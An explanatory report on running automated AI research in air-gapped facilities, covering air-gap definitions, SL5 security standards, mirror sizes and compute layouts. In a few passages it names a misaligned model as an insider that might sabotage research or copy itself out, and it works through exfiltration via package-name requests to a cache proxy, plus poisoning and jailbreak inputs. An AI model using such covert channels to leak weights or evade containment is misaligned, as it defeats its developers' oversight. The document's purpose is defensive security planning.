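# Running automated AI research behind an air gap: packages, data and compute

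## What an air gap is and why AI research is hard to put behind one

An air gap separates computer networks so that no cable or radio link joins them and data crosses only when a person carries it. Governments keep some of their most sensitive systems behind one. In the past few years, security researchers have proposed doing much the same with AI companies' strongest models. Over the same period, those companies have started using these models to do AI research, which relies heavily on the internet.

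The proposals start from the *frontier weights*, the learned parameters of a developer's most capable model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND explained that stealing them gives a thief the model without having to pay for training, collect the data or do the research behind it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still has to know the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

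*Automated AI research* means AI agents carrying out machine-learning experiments with little human help. An agent reads earlier papers and results, proposes a change to, say, a training method, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of specialised chips, analyses the measurements, and starts again. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes most day-to-day research as a chain of decisions about what to do next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested Claude on such decisions at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Any of these decisions may require a paper, software library or dataset that the agent does not yet have.

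### The air gap and its look-alikes

The usual American definition of an air gap comes from CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems. The systems must have no physical connection, and "any logical connection is not automated", so data moves between them only by hand, under human control. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, reprints this entry, and NIST, the US standards agency, includes terms from CNSSI 4009 in its *Glossary*.

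Data must cross an air gap under human control. A facility that receives a crate of disks every Monday can still be air-gapped, but one where a program copies a small file across every night is not, even if the copying goes through a switch that is never connected to both networks at once.

People use the term more loosely than this, and NIST warns against treating most of its glossary entries as official. The security vendor BlastWave, in its glossary entry *air gap*, uses "virtual air gap" for a network that keeps untrusted people out through access control. Under the CNSSI wording, that is a connected network with strict rules. Three other arrangements are also treated as air gaps. They differ in their *return traffic*, meaning any signal that must travel from the sealed side to the outside for a service to work.

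| Arrangement | Physical link to outside | What moves the data | Return traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | None | A person | None |
| Firewall with an allow-list | Yes | Software, on request from inside | Yes |
| Cache proxy | Yes, through the proxy | Software, on request from inside | Yes |
| One-way transfer device, pointing inward | Yes, in one direction | Software, pushing from outside | None |

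A firewall with an allow-list lets machines inside open connections to a short list of approved addresses and drops everything else. Even a download over such a connection sends data out, because the machine inside has to make a request and then keep acknowledging what it receives. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints passages from NIST's catalogue of security controls describing devices that filter traffic by packet header or by message content. A header shows where a message is going, but it is much harder to judge automatically what the message means. If the list includes a site where anyone can post, machines inside can send data out by posting it there.

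A cache proxy is a server that stores copies of software packages and fetches any it lacks from the internet when a machine inside requests them. The research machines can send information out through the proxy even though they have no outside route of their own, because each request for a package it lacks makes the proxy send that package's name to a public server. Choosing one name out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, so anyone who controls the requests on the inside and can watch them on the outside has a slow but working channel.

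A one-way transfer device, or data diode, is hardware that can pass data in only one direction. When a diode feeds a network, a service that waits for a request or an acknowledgement from inside stops working unless somebody outside has guessed what to send. Strictly, such a network is isolated but not air-gapped, because a fixed device touches both sides and data flows without a person carrying it. A diode may well be better than an air gap for keeping secrets in, because a person who can carry disks in can usually carry disks out.

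### Security Level 5 and its attacker

How much of this a company needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 scale defines five security levels by the attacker that each could probably stop. To build it, RAND interviewed some thirty experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks, and estimated which attackers could manage each. Security Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. Security Level 5, or SL5, is meant to stop the handful of operations that are the most capable states' top priorities.

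RAND cautiously defined its top level, SL5, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of this kind. The SL5 benchmark includes a completely isolated network for storing the weights and eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that fully reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed more about this level than about lower ones. Some thought the Level 3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures they expected to reduce productivity most were among the most controversial, and isolation is plainly one such measure.

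The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes the attacker more concretely. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion for a single target. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. By comparison, RAND cites an estimate that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in all its cyber operations.

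An attacker like this has ways in besides the network. Thiergart and colleagues also list insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, leaked emissions from equipment, and inputs crafted to subvert AI systems. They count a misaligned or compromised model as a form of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but this first version contains no measures aimed specifically at it. That is a sizeable omission for a facility full of research agents, because the agents would write most of the requests for outside material, so a model could be what "controls the requests on the inside" of a cache proxy.

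### Three things to protect

RAND limited its report to theft of the weights, partly because weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture. The weights take up terabytes, and few legitimate uses need to read them out in full. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many more people need to know it.

Research ideas are like the architecture in this respect. A description of a new training method may fit on a page, and that page could be very valuable to a rival with its own chips. Thiergart and colleagues therefore extend protection to research and software that would help an adversary develop comparable capabilities, and to the model's outputs, which an adversary could use to train an imitation.

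The difference in size changes what counts as a leak. At ten bits per package name, sending a 2,000-character description (about 16,000 bits) through the cache proxy would take 1,600 requests, which a busy population of agents might make during normal work. Sending one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take 800 billion requests. The same proxy could therefore be tolerable for a company that worries only about its weights and unacceptable for one that wants to keep its methods secret. Discussions of "securing the model" often treat these two cases as one, which probably explains much of the disagreement about how much isolation is enough.

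An attacker can also compromise the integrity of the research without taking anything out. A state that wants a rival's programme to fail could plant poisoned training data or a doctored software package, causing the agents to draw false conclusions or build a hidden flaw into the next model. Agents are exposed in a way that older software was not, because they can treat text they read as instructions. Thiergart and colleagues write that outside data may carry poisoning attempts and jailbreak attempts (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules), and they concede that the best available detection is insufficient against a sophisticated adversary. A one-way device does not protect against these attacks, because the malicious data travels in the permitted direction.

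### How much of the research AI now does

The difficulty of putting AI research behind an air gap matters more as AI does more of that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads" was 26% in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). In February, it was below 1%.

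IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes the method in detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which the research group Epoch AI had proposed. At the second-highest grade, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. None of the measured work reached full autonomy, but the AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

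The evidence for a figure as exact as 26% is weak because the company used its own models to grade its own models. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because a lenient grader would have inflated February's number too if the same method produced both.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides an outside check, though it measures something different. It spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI assistance. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from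 other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. The redactions suggest that the company considers its research ideas worth hiding. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

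Thiergart and colleagues had anticipated this. They name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Their reasoning is partly economic. As models take over research, more of a model's value comes from the work it does inside the company and less from selling access to it. This gives states stronger reasons to steal such a model, or to stop a rival from having one.

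### Why research strains the boundary

That shift in value may make isolation easier in one respect. RAND's 2024 benchmark called for complete isolation of the weights "except for production use", an exception needed because customers reach a model over the internet. A model used for internal research has no customers, so the main commercial reason for a connection no longer applies.

Research needs outside material that is hard to list in advance. The operators of an isolated control system in a power station know what software it will run next year. A research agent's next experiment, however, depends on the result of the last one, and so do the papers, packages and datasets it needs. Staff can stock the facility with copies of everything that seems likely to be useful, but the agents will sometimes need something that isn't there.

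The volume makes this worse. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 alone, not all of them in research. If one decision in 10,000 called for something the facility did not have, that would come to about 100,000 requests a month, or over 3,000 a day. Under the strict definition of an air gap, a person has to carry the answers across. People can carry them in batches, but the agents then have to wait for the batch. This *import delay*, the time from a request to the arrival of the missing item, slows the research. A live connection would remove most of the delay but bring back the return traffic.

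Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in an inner enclave and run the agents' experiments outside it, in a wider network that is itself air-gapped. If the wider network already stores what the agents need, nothing has to cross the outer boundary to supply it. The open question is whether stored copies and one-way transfers can supply everything automated research needs, or whether at least one need requires a two-way connection into the facility that holds the weights.

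## What a research agent needs from outside, with sizes and rates

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a training method from a paper published last week. The paper reports that a small language model learns mathematics with a fifth less compute if it sees easy problems before hard ones. The agent has to reproduce the result, try the method on a second model and report whether it is worth a larger run. This is an ordinary task, and nearly every step uses something made outside the company.

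### One task from start to finish

The agent starts with the paper, a file of a few megabytes. The paper's method relies on a way of scoring difficulty that it describes in one line, citing earlier work, so the agent also needs some of the forty or so references. Most of these are years old and would be in any decent collection, but one is a blog post.

The agent then needs the code, which the paper links to in a repository. This is a folder of program files that the authors store on a public hosting site and keep correcting after publication. The repository is small too, but its setup script downloads more files from other addresses when it runs.

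The script also installs Python packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that depend on further packages. Before installing a package, the package manager conda looks up every package it might depend on. In conda's *Sharded repodata*, a request for Python brings up 35 package names, and a request for vaex, a library for handling large tables, brings up 678. An experiment can therefore fail because it lacks a package that the paper never mentions.

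The Python packages run on top of a Linux distribution's system packages and the drivers that let software use the graphics processors (GPUs). Staff normally install the drivers, and an agent cannot easily change them. Many projects bundle everything above the driver into a container image, a packaged copy of a working system that is often ten gigabytes or more. If the image requires a newer driver than the cluster has, the experiment may not start.

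For its baseline, the agent needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters is 16 GB. The agent also needs the training problems and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. Some benchmarks include the answers, but for others the organisers keep the answers on their own server so that nobody can train on them, and score submissions themselves.

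Partway through, the installation fails with an obscure error and the agent searches the web for a fix. After training, the agent has thousands of written solutions to grade. A simple program can check a final number but not the reasoning, so the paper used a commercial model as a grader. The agent needs the same grader or a substitute.

The last item is time on the *experiment cluster*, the chips used to test research ideas, as distinct from those that run the agents. The agents need this from outside only if the company has put the cluster outside the boundary.

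### How large the public collections are

Most of these items come from a handful of public collections. A *mirror* is a copy of all or selected parts of such a collection, kept inside the boundary and usable with no outside connection. Whether mirrors are practical depends first on how big the collections are and how quickly they change.

PyPI is the main public repository of Python packages. In about August 2026, it reported that its release files totaled 43.6 TB. In a blog post the same month, PyPI (2026) put the package archives in its cloud storage at about 100 TB, without explaining the difference. The storage may include files that users can no longer install, but it would be prudent to plan for the larger figure. A few packages are surprisingly large. All the releases of torch, the PyTorch library on which much AI research runs, total 271 GB. The nightly test builds of TensorFlow,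 another machine-learning library, total nearly 1.8 TB, and few agents would need them.

PyPI does not give its daily growth in bytes, but other figures allow a rough estimate. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), from piwheels, a project that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, counted 8.2 million package versions in March 2026. Dividing PyPI's 43.6 TB by that number gives 5.3 MB per version. Each version has at least one file, so the average file is at most 5.3 MB. Unless new files are much bigger than old ones, the inflow in 2025 was probably below 57 GB a day.

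*Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (Open Source Security Foundation, 2026) reports that PyPI was gaining nearly 900 packages a day, up from roughly 360 in 2025. If the number of files has grown in proportion, PyPI now receives about 140 GB a day. PyPI attributes some of its extra server load to AI agents that install packages, so a facility sized for this year's figures could be too small next year.

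The size figures for conda-forge, a community collection that also covers software written in other languages, are poor. In *Total SIze of Conda forge repo* (2021), manjunath ke had read that the collection took up 90 GB but had already downloaded 230 GB without finishing. Wolf Vollprecht replied with an estimate of about 3 TB for all platforms and at least 800 GB for Linux. Anaconda, the company that created conda, still gives 3 TB in its documentation, next to a figure of 10 TB for PyPI that is plainly out of date. The number of versions on PyPI nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, and similar growth would put conda-forge at about 9 TB, with 3 or 4 GB added on an average day. A facility could save much of this space by keeping only recent builds, since prefix.dev's *50x faster solves with sharded repodata* gives about 1.5 million packages under only 25,100 names, but the agents would then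 have trouble rerunning old experiments.

An AI research agent has less use for npm, the main JavaScript repository, though it would need some of it to build dashboards or run copies of websites. Pinckney and Guha (2023), in *npm-follower*, archived 35 million package versions in 24 TB and found about a million more appearing each month. At their average size of 730 KB, that adds 24 GB a day, and at that rate the total would now be about 55 TB. They calculated that discarding every file above 16 MB would halve the archive and still keep 99.12% of the files, but it would also remove npm's own command-line program. Their archive keeps versions that disappear from the live repository, which lost more than 335,000 in ten months, as would any mirror that never deletes anything.

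Linux distributions are smaller. In about June 2026, Debian's *Mirror Size* gave 5.6 TB for the whole Debian archive, of which a facility with ordinary 64-bit servers would need about 1.3 TB. The whole archive was 4.7 TB in about January, which implies net growth of about 5 GB a day. Daily downloads are larger than this because new versions replace old ones. *Evaluating Project Mirroring by Cost vs Profit*, an undated and clearly old analysis of about fifty mirrors, reports that a Debian mirror downloaded 2.65 GB a day but grew by only 0.44 GB. The same ratio today would mean downloading about 30 GB a day. This fits reasonably well with a log from Debian (2026), which shows that on 4 January one mirror received 6.4 GB in one of the four updates Debian normally publishes each day.

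Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, put its full package archive at 3.6 TB in September 2025. A single release for 64-bit PC processors, Noble, needed 625 GB in April 2026, according to Ubuntu's mirroring documentation. Ubuntu suggests saving space by leaving out the section with proprietary drivers, but an AI facility needs that section for Nvidia's GPU drivers.

The papers take up little space. The complete set on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning papers first appear, was about 5.6 TB in March 2023, including PDFs and source files. It was growing by around 100 GB a month, so it is probably about 10 TB now. The bulk files are updated only about once a month, so a copy made from them could lack last week's papers. The *Bulk Access Overview* recommends arXiv's export service for new papers. Staff outside the boundary could collect each day's papers there and send them in.

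The web is larger but still feasible to import. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large sample of public web pages. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announced 2.14 billion pages, which take up 93 TB compressed, or 6.4 TB as plain text. Importing one such crawl a month would require transferring an average of 3.1 TB a day for the full pages, or about 0.2 TB a day for the text.

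The Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for open models and datasets, is far too big to copy whole, so a facility has to choose what it takes. The Hub held more than 77 petabytes (77,000 TB) in October 2025, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0*. In June 2026, Chaumond (2026), a co-founder of the company, wrote that storage had doubled in five months and would pass 1,000 petabytes by the end of the year at that rate. His projection implies about 380 petabytes in June and an average inflow of 1.3 petabytes a day over the previous five months. That is about five times the October figure, eight months later, so the two figures may not count the same things.

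Popularity is an obvious basis for choosing which models to stock. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. A stock of 200 models would therefore meet about half of ordinary demand, but the other half is spread across some two million models, and a research agent is probably more likely than most users to need an obscure one. Updates to the stock can be small. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the Hub splits files into 64 KB chunks and skips any chunk it already has. This helps when a dataset gains a few rows, but probably much less when a model is retrained, because training changes most of the parameters.

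The table below lists these figures with the other items in the task. The tolerable delays are rough estimates of how long the agent could wait before it would do better to work on something else.

| Need | Total size | Daily change | Tolerable delay | Does a stored copy suffice? | Return traffic needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages (PyPI) | 43.6 to 100 TB (Aug 2026) | 57 to 140 GB (estimate) | Days | Yes | No |
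| conda-forge packages | 3 TB (Aug 2021), perhaps 9 TB now | 3 to 4 GB (estimate) | Days | Yes | No |
| JavaScript packages (npm) | 24 TB (2023), perhaps 55 TB now | 24 GB (2023) | Weeks | Yes | No |
| Linux packages and GPU drivers | Debian 5.6 TB (June 2026), Ubuntu 3.6 TB (Sept 2025) | About 30 GB for Debian (estimate) | Weeks, less for security fixes | Yes | No |
| Papers (arXiv) | 5.6 TB (Mar 2023), perhaps 10 TB now | 3 GB (2023) | A day or two | Yes | No |
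| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 93 TB per crawl, 6.4 TB as text (Aug 2026) | 3.1 TB, or 0.2 TB as text | A month | Yes, for reading | No |
| Open models and datasets (Hub) | Over 77 PB (Oct 2025) | About 1.3 PB (2026, estimate) | Days | A selection, for most tasks | No |
| Code repositories and container images | Megabytes to tens of gigabytes each | Varies | Days | A selection, for most tasks | No |
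| Benchmark with published answers | Usually small | Rare | Weeks | Yes | No |
| Benchmark scored on the organisers' server | Not public | Rare | Days | No | Yes, unless the organisers hand over the test |
| Web search | Far larger than any one crawl | Constant | Seconds to minutes | Only with a search engine inside | Yes, if the engine is outside |
| Grader model | Gigabytes to terabytes | A few releases a year | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if the weights are available | Yes, for a commercial service |
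| Websites for practice | Varies by site | Varies | Seconds | Only as a working clone | Yes, for the real site |
| Cluster time | Not applicable | Not applicable | Hours | Not applicable | No, if the cluster is inside |

### Which needs force a connection

Most of the rows are bulk needs that staff can identify before any agent starts work, such as packages, operating systems, older papers, popular models and public benchmarks. Demand for this material is repetitive. PyPI's delivery network answers just under 99% of requests from copies it already holds. Agents inside a facility would probably also request the same files repeatedly, and a local mirror would supply them.

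Other needs come up only in the middle of a task. In the example, these are the blog post, the extra files that the setup script fetches, and perhaps an obscure dataset. Filtering by popularity is a poor way to catch them. A mirror that left out packages with only one version ever released, which make up 29.3% of PyPI according to piwheels, would very likely lack the software released with last week's paper.

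People outside can send files the agent may need without waiting for a request, because the files already exist and are the same whoever asks for them. This avoids the need for a two-way connection to tell someone outside what the agent wants. They could, for example, send in every new machine-learning paper along with whatever code and data it links to. Much of this would go unused, but a single repository takes few resources to send. If the agent needs something they didn't send, a person can read its request and carry it outside by hand. Even then, an observer could tell what the company is working on from a run of requests for papers on one narrow subject.

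Live services are different because they produce each answer in response to a specific input. A search engine ranks pages for a particular query, and a grader marks a particular solution. There are too many possible inputs to work out every answer in advance and send them in. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^40 possible ten-word strings, and even if only a tiny fraction make sense as queries, there are far too many to store. The same is true of practice websites. In an experiment on training agents to shop online, each page would depend on everything the agent had clicked before. Either the agent's input leaves the facility, which is return traffic, or the service has to run inside.

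A company needs to know which services it can bring inside and how good the replacements are. It can replace web search with its own search engine over stored pages. That engine would probably find the fix for an error message if the problem is older than the last crawl. It would do badly with a bug that appeared this week, and new code is quite likely to bring bugs of that kind.

The company can use an open-weight model or one of its own as the grader. Two graders rarely give the same scores, so the agent could no longer compare its scores directly with those in the paper. It would also have to train the baseline and grade both sets of solutions with the new grader. That takes more compute, but a careful researcher would arguably do it anyway. A company that uses its own frontier model for both jobs also risks inflated scores for solutions that resemble the model's own.

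The websites agents practise on may be the easiest outside resource to replace. A working clone of a shop, with invented customers and stock, can restart from the same state after every attempt, unlike the real shop, whose owner would also object to thousands of agents placing orders. However, building enough varied clones takes work, and agents that practise only on clones may learn quirks that real sites don't share.

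The company cannot copy a benchmark whose organisers keep the answers secret, or a rival's commercial model. For the benchmark, it could ask the organisers for a copy under a confidentiality agreement, or write its own test. For the rival's model, staff outside the air gap can run public test questions on it and send the answers in. This reveals nothing about the company's research because the questions are already public.

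The remaining queries contain secrets and also need a service that the company can't run itself. For instance, an agent might send an unpublished training method to a rival's model for criticism. A company that wants to protect its research ideas would have to forbid this even on an ordinary connected network, since the query would reveal the method to a competitor. So no step in this task strictly requires a two-way connection, though some of the replacements are worse or older than the real services.

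### The initial stock and the daily delivery

A generous allowance could include most of the collections in full and a large selection from the rest. The quantities below for models, datasets, container images and code repositories are assumptions, since a company's needs depend on its research. They allow for five new models or datasets, ten new images and a thousand new repositories a day.

| Material | Initial stock | Daily delivery |
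|---|---|---|
| PyPI, complete | 100 TB | 140 GB |
| npm, complete | 55 TB | 25 GB |
| conda-forge, complete | 9 TB | 5 GB |
| Debian and Ubuntu, complete | 9 TB | 60 GB |
| arXiv, complete | 10 TB | 3 GB |
| One full web crawl and a year of crawls as text | 170 TB | 210 GB (text only) |
| 1,000 models and datasets of 200 GB each | 200 TB | 1,000 GB |
| 1,000 container images of 20 GB each | 20 TB | 200 GB |
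| A million code repositories of 50 MB each | 50 TB | 50 GB |
| **Total** | **About 620 TB** | **About 1.7 TB** |

The initial stock would fit on 31 hard disks of 20 TB each, or about twice as many with a spare copy. The daily delivery would fit on a single disk. Sent over a one-way link, it would average about 160 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home broadband connection. Adding every full web crawl would raise the daily delivery to 4.8 TB, or about 440 megabits per second.

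These totals depend heavily on which models and datasets the facility takes, since models and datasets make up about a third of the stock and well over half of the daily delivery. If the facility deleted nothing, a year of deliveries would roughly double the stock. It could cut the volume substantially by taking fewer large models, but its agents would more often lack a baseline they need.

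## Where to put the weights, the agents and the experiment cluster

The packages, papers and open models that a research facility needs fit on a few dozen disks, and one copy can serve every agent inside. Staff cannot stockpile computing time, because each experiment uses up the chip hours it runs on. Stored results reduce the need for chips a little. For instance, downloading an open-weight model saves an agent the work of training it. But a new experiment has no stored results to draw on. Either the facility has the chips to run it inside the boundary, or the agent's code has to go out to chips elsewhere and the results have to come back as return traffic.

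### How much computing goes to experiments

Suppose the agent tests last week's training method by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 4.8 × 10^20 operations for this run. To estimate cost, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that ordinary training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On Nvidia's H800, the paper's standard chip, the run would take about 540 chip-hours at 25% of peak speed, or a little over four hours on 128 chips, and would cost $800 to $1,600. A thousand such runs a day would occupy about 22,500 chips around the clock and cost $300 million to $600 million a year.

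The leading developers spend far more than that. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. Older figures show a similar split. Epoch AI, working from press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for serving. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, according to reports that Epoch AI compiled, compared with the roughly $5 billion that Denain and Wu give for its R&D.

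Only a small part of R&D spending goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough. A single MiniMax video model may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and leaving out that family of models lowers the company's share to about 12%. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the spending.

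If these proportions hold for other developers, experiments and similar research work take up half to two-thirds of all computing, final runs take 6 to 17%, and serving takes most of the rest. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, and that experiments leave chips idle more often than long training runs do. Spending is still arguably the better measure for planning a building, because an idle chip takes up as much room as a busy one.

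Spending on compute is also growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If demand quadrupled every year, it would grow sixteenfold during the two years a facility might take to build. Growth will probably slow before then, although Downing reports that Anthropic has contracts for chips worth $800 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

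A company could start by sealing off only the research that AI agents carry out. Such research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D computing in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Designing a building around that figure would be unwise because Claude's share of the research is rising quickly.

A further difficulty is that some AI companies don't own most of the compute they use. OpenAI owned little of its computing hardware in 2024, and MiniMax rents everything it uses for R&D. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. Sealing a cluster means controlling which cables leave the building, who enters it and what they carry, and a tenant may not be able to arrange that quickly. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within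 six months of deciding to. That is too short to build a large data centre, so suitable buildings would have to exist beforehand.

### Three layouts

The agents must run in the same place as the frontier weights, because an agent is a running frontier model and the chips that run it must hold its weights. The experiment cluster can be with them or separate, so its location is the main decision. The table sets out three possibilities, leaving aside the patches and repairs that all of them need.

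| Layout | What enters from outside | What leaves | Computing inside the seal | What a thief could learn from a hacked experiment machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. One sealed facility | Software, papers and data | Finished results and models for release | All research computing, at one site | Potentially everything, including the weights |
| B. A weight enclave inside a sealed research network | Software, papers and data | Finished results and models for release | All research computing, at one or more sites | Methods, code, results and smaller models |
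| C. Sealed weights with experiments on connected clusters | Software, papers, data and a steady flow of experiment results | A steady flow of experiment code, plus finished work | The agents and all work on the frontier weights | Methods, code, results and smaller models, with an internet connection to send them over |

None of these protects a copy of the weights that the company keeps elsewhere. If the company sells access to the same model, it needs a second copy on servers that customers can reach, and a thief would probably target that copy. Isolating the research is therefore most useful for models that the company has not released or does not intend to release.

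A single sealed facility is the simplest to describe and has only one boundary to guard, but everything inside it shares a network. Agents may write and run thousands of programs a day that no person has read. Any of these programs, or a doctored package that one installs, could search the network for the weights. Only the outer boundary would then stop the weights from leaving the facility.

It makes more sense to apply strict rules near the weights and looser ones elsewhere than to have a person approve every program before it runs. Universal approval would protect the weights better, but a four-hour trial on a small model would then need the same approval as a program that reads the weights, the company's most valuable file. Applying different rules requires a second boundary.

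### The SL5 draft's two boundaries

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues draw the outer boundary around a *sealed research network*, where staff develop models and run experiments. It has no connection to any external network and no parts that the public can reach. Outside data first goes to a separate staging area for screening. Inside the network are one or more *weight enclaves*, smaller networks that contain the frontier weights and only the systems that need access to them.

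The two zones have different rules for code. Inside an enclave, only programs on an approved list can run, and staff must test and cryptographically sign each one before installing it. The signature lets a machine check who approved the program and that nobody has changed it since. The chips also check signatures, down to the individual mathematical routines in a model's calculations. Nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave, by trying a line, looking at the output and trying another.

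In the wider network, agents can run code that humans have not fully reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues name automated AI research as a primary reason for allowing this. The experiments run in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. An agent testing last week's training method on a small model would work on both sides of the inner boundary. The frontier model runs in the enclave and outputs text, including commands. A program in the wider network runs those commands on a confined machine to train the small model, then returns the output to the enclave as part of the next prompt.

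This exchange goes both ways and may happen thousands of times in one task. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but they don't meet the strict definition because software passes the messages automatically. The traffic never leaves the sealed research network, so it creates no connection to the outside. But because the exchange goes both ways, the inner boundary cannot simply block data from coming out, and the draft relies on a hardware limit on outbound bandwidth there.

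A thief who took over a confined machine could read the experiment's code, its results and any small models it had trained, which may be enough to reveal a valuable new method. The thief would still need a way to get this information out of the sealed research network. Stealing the weights as well would also require getting past the inner boundary.

The physical rules also apply to the experiment cluster, even though it is outside the enclave. Every machine with a network path to protected information has to be in a hardened area that follows the US government's standards for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive intelligence. These areas have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Only people with the highest of the draft's five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The same rules apply to offices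 where researchers log in and to data centres. A company that now spends half to two-thirds of its computing budget on experiments would have to house all the chips it uses for them in hardened areas.

The hardware rules are much stricter in the enclaves than in the experiment cluster. Chips in the enclaves must sit in shielded racks, resist tampering, encrypt what they send one another and be able to block the host computer's access to their memory. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips don't meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the host's processor. Chip designers need years to change such features. Since the requirements apply only to the enclaves, a company can fill the experiment cluster with chips on sale today, which probably makes the two-boundary layout much cheaper than applying enclave rules throughout.

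The sealed research network can extend over several sites. At each end of a link between them, the company must install two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that if an attacker has found or planted a flaw in one, the other still protects the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this is enough against a state over long distances. Enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area also needs hardened conduit and alarms along the cable. It is unclear whether this requirement covers an answer sent from the model to a researcher in an office in another city. If it does, working from distant offices would be impractical.

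The draft has changed little since March 2026. A web copy of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, marked as updated on 4 June, is still labelled version 0.1.

### Experiments that touch the weights

The code rules work well for an agent that trains an 8-billion-parameter model in the wider network. If the agent's method succeeds, any test of whether it also improves the frontier model has to run in the enclave. So do fine-tuning the frontier model, studying its internal workings and, in most cases, training its successor. These experiments are often the most important to the company, and they come under the strictest rules. How much the rules hinder them depends on the kind of work.

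Fine-tuning may be the easiest, because many fine-tuning experiments change only the data or settings. Staff could sign one flexible training program, and the agents could then run it hundreds of times with different inputs. A new loss function would still need new code and a new signature.

Reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, is more awkward. Scoring a programming task requires running the program the model wrote, which cannot run in the enclave because nobody has signed it. The enclave would have to send the model's programs to scoring machines in the wider network and receive the scores back. This is feasible because programs are short, but the training run would depend on a busy two-way link.

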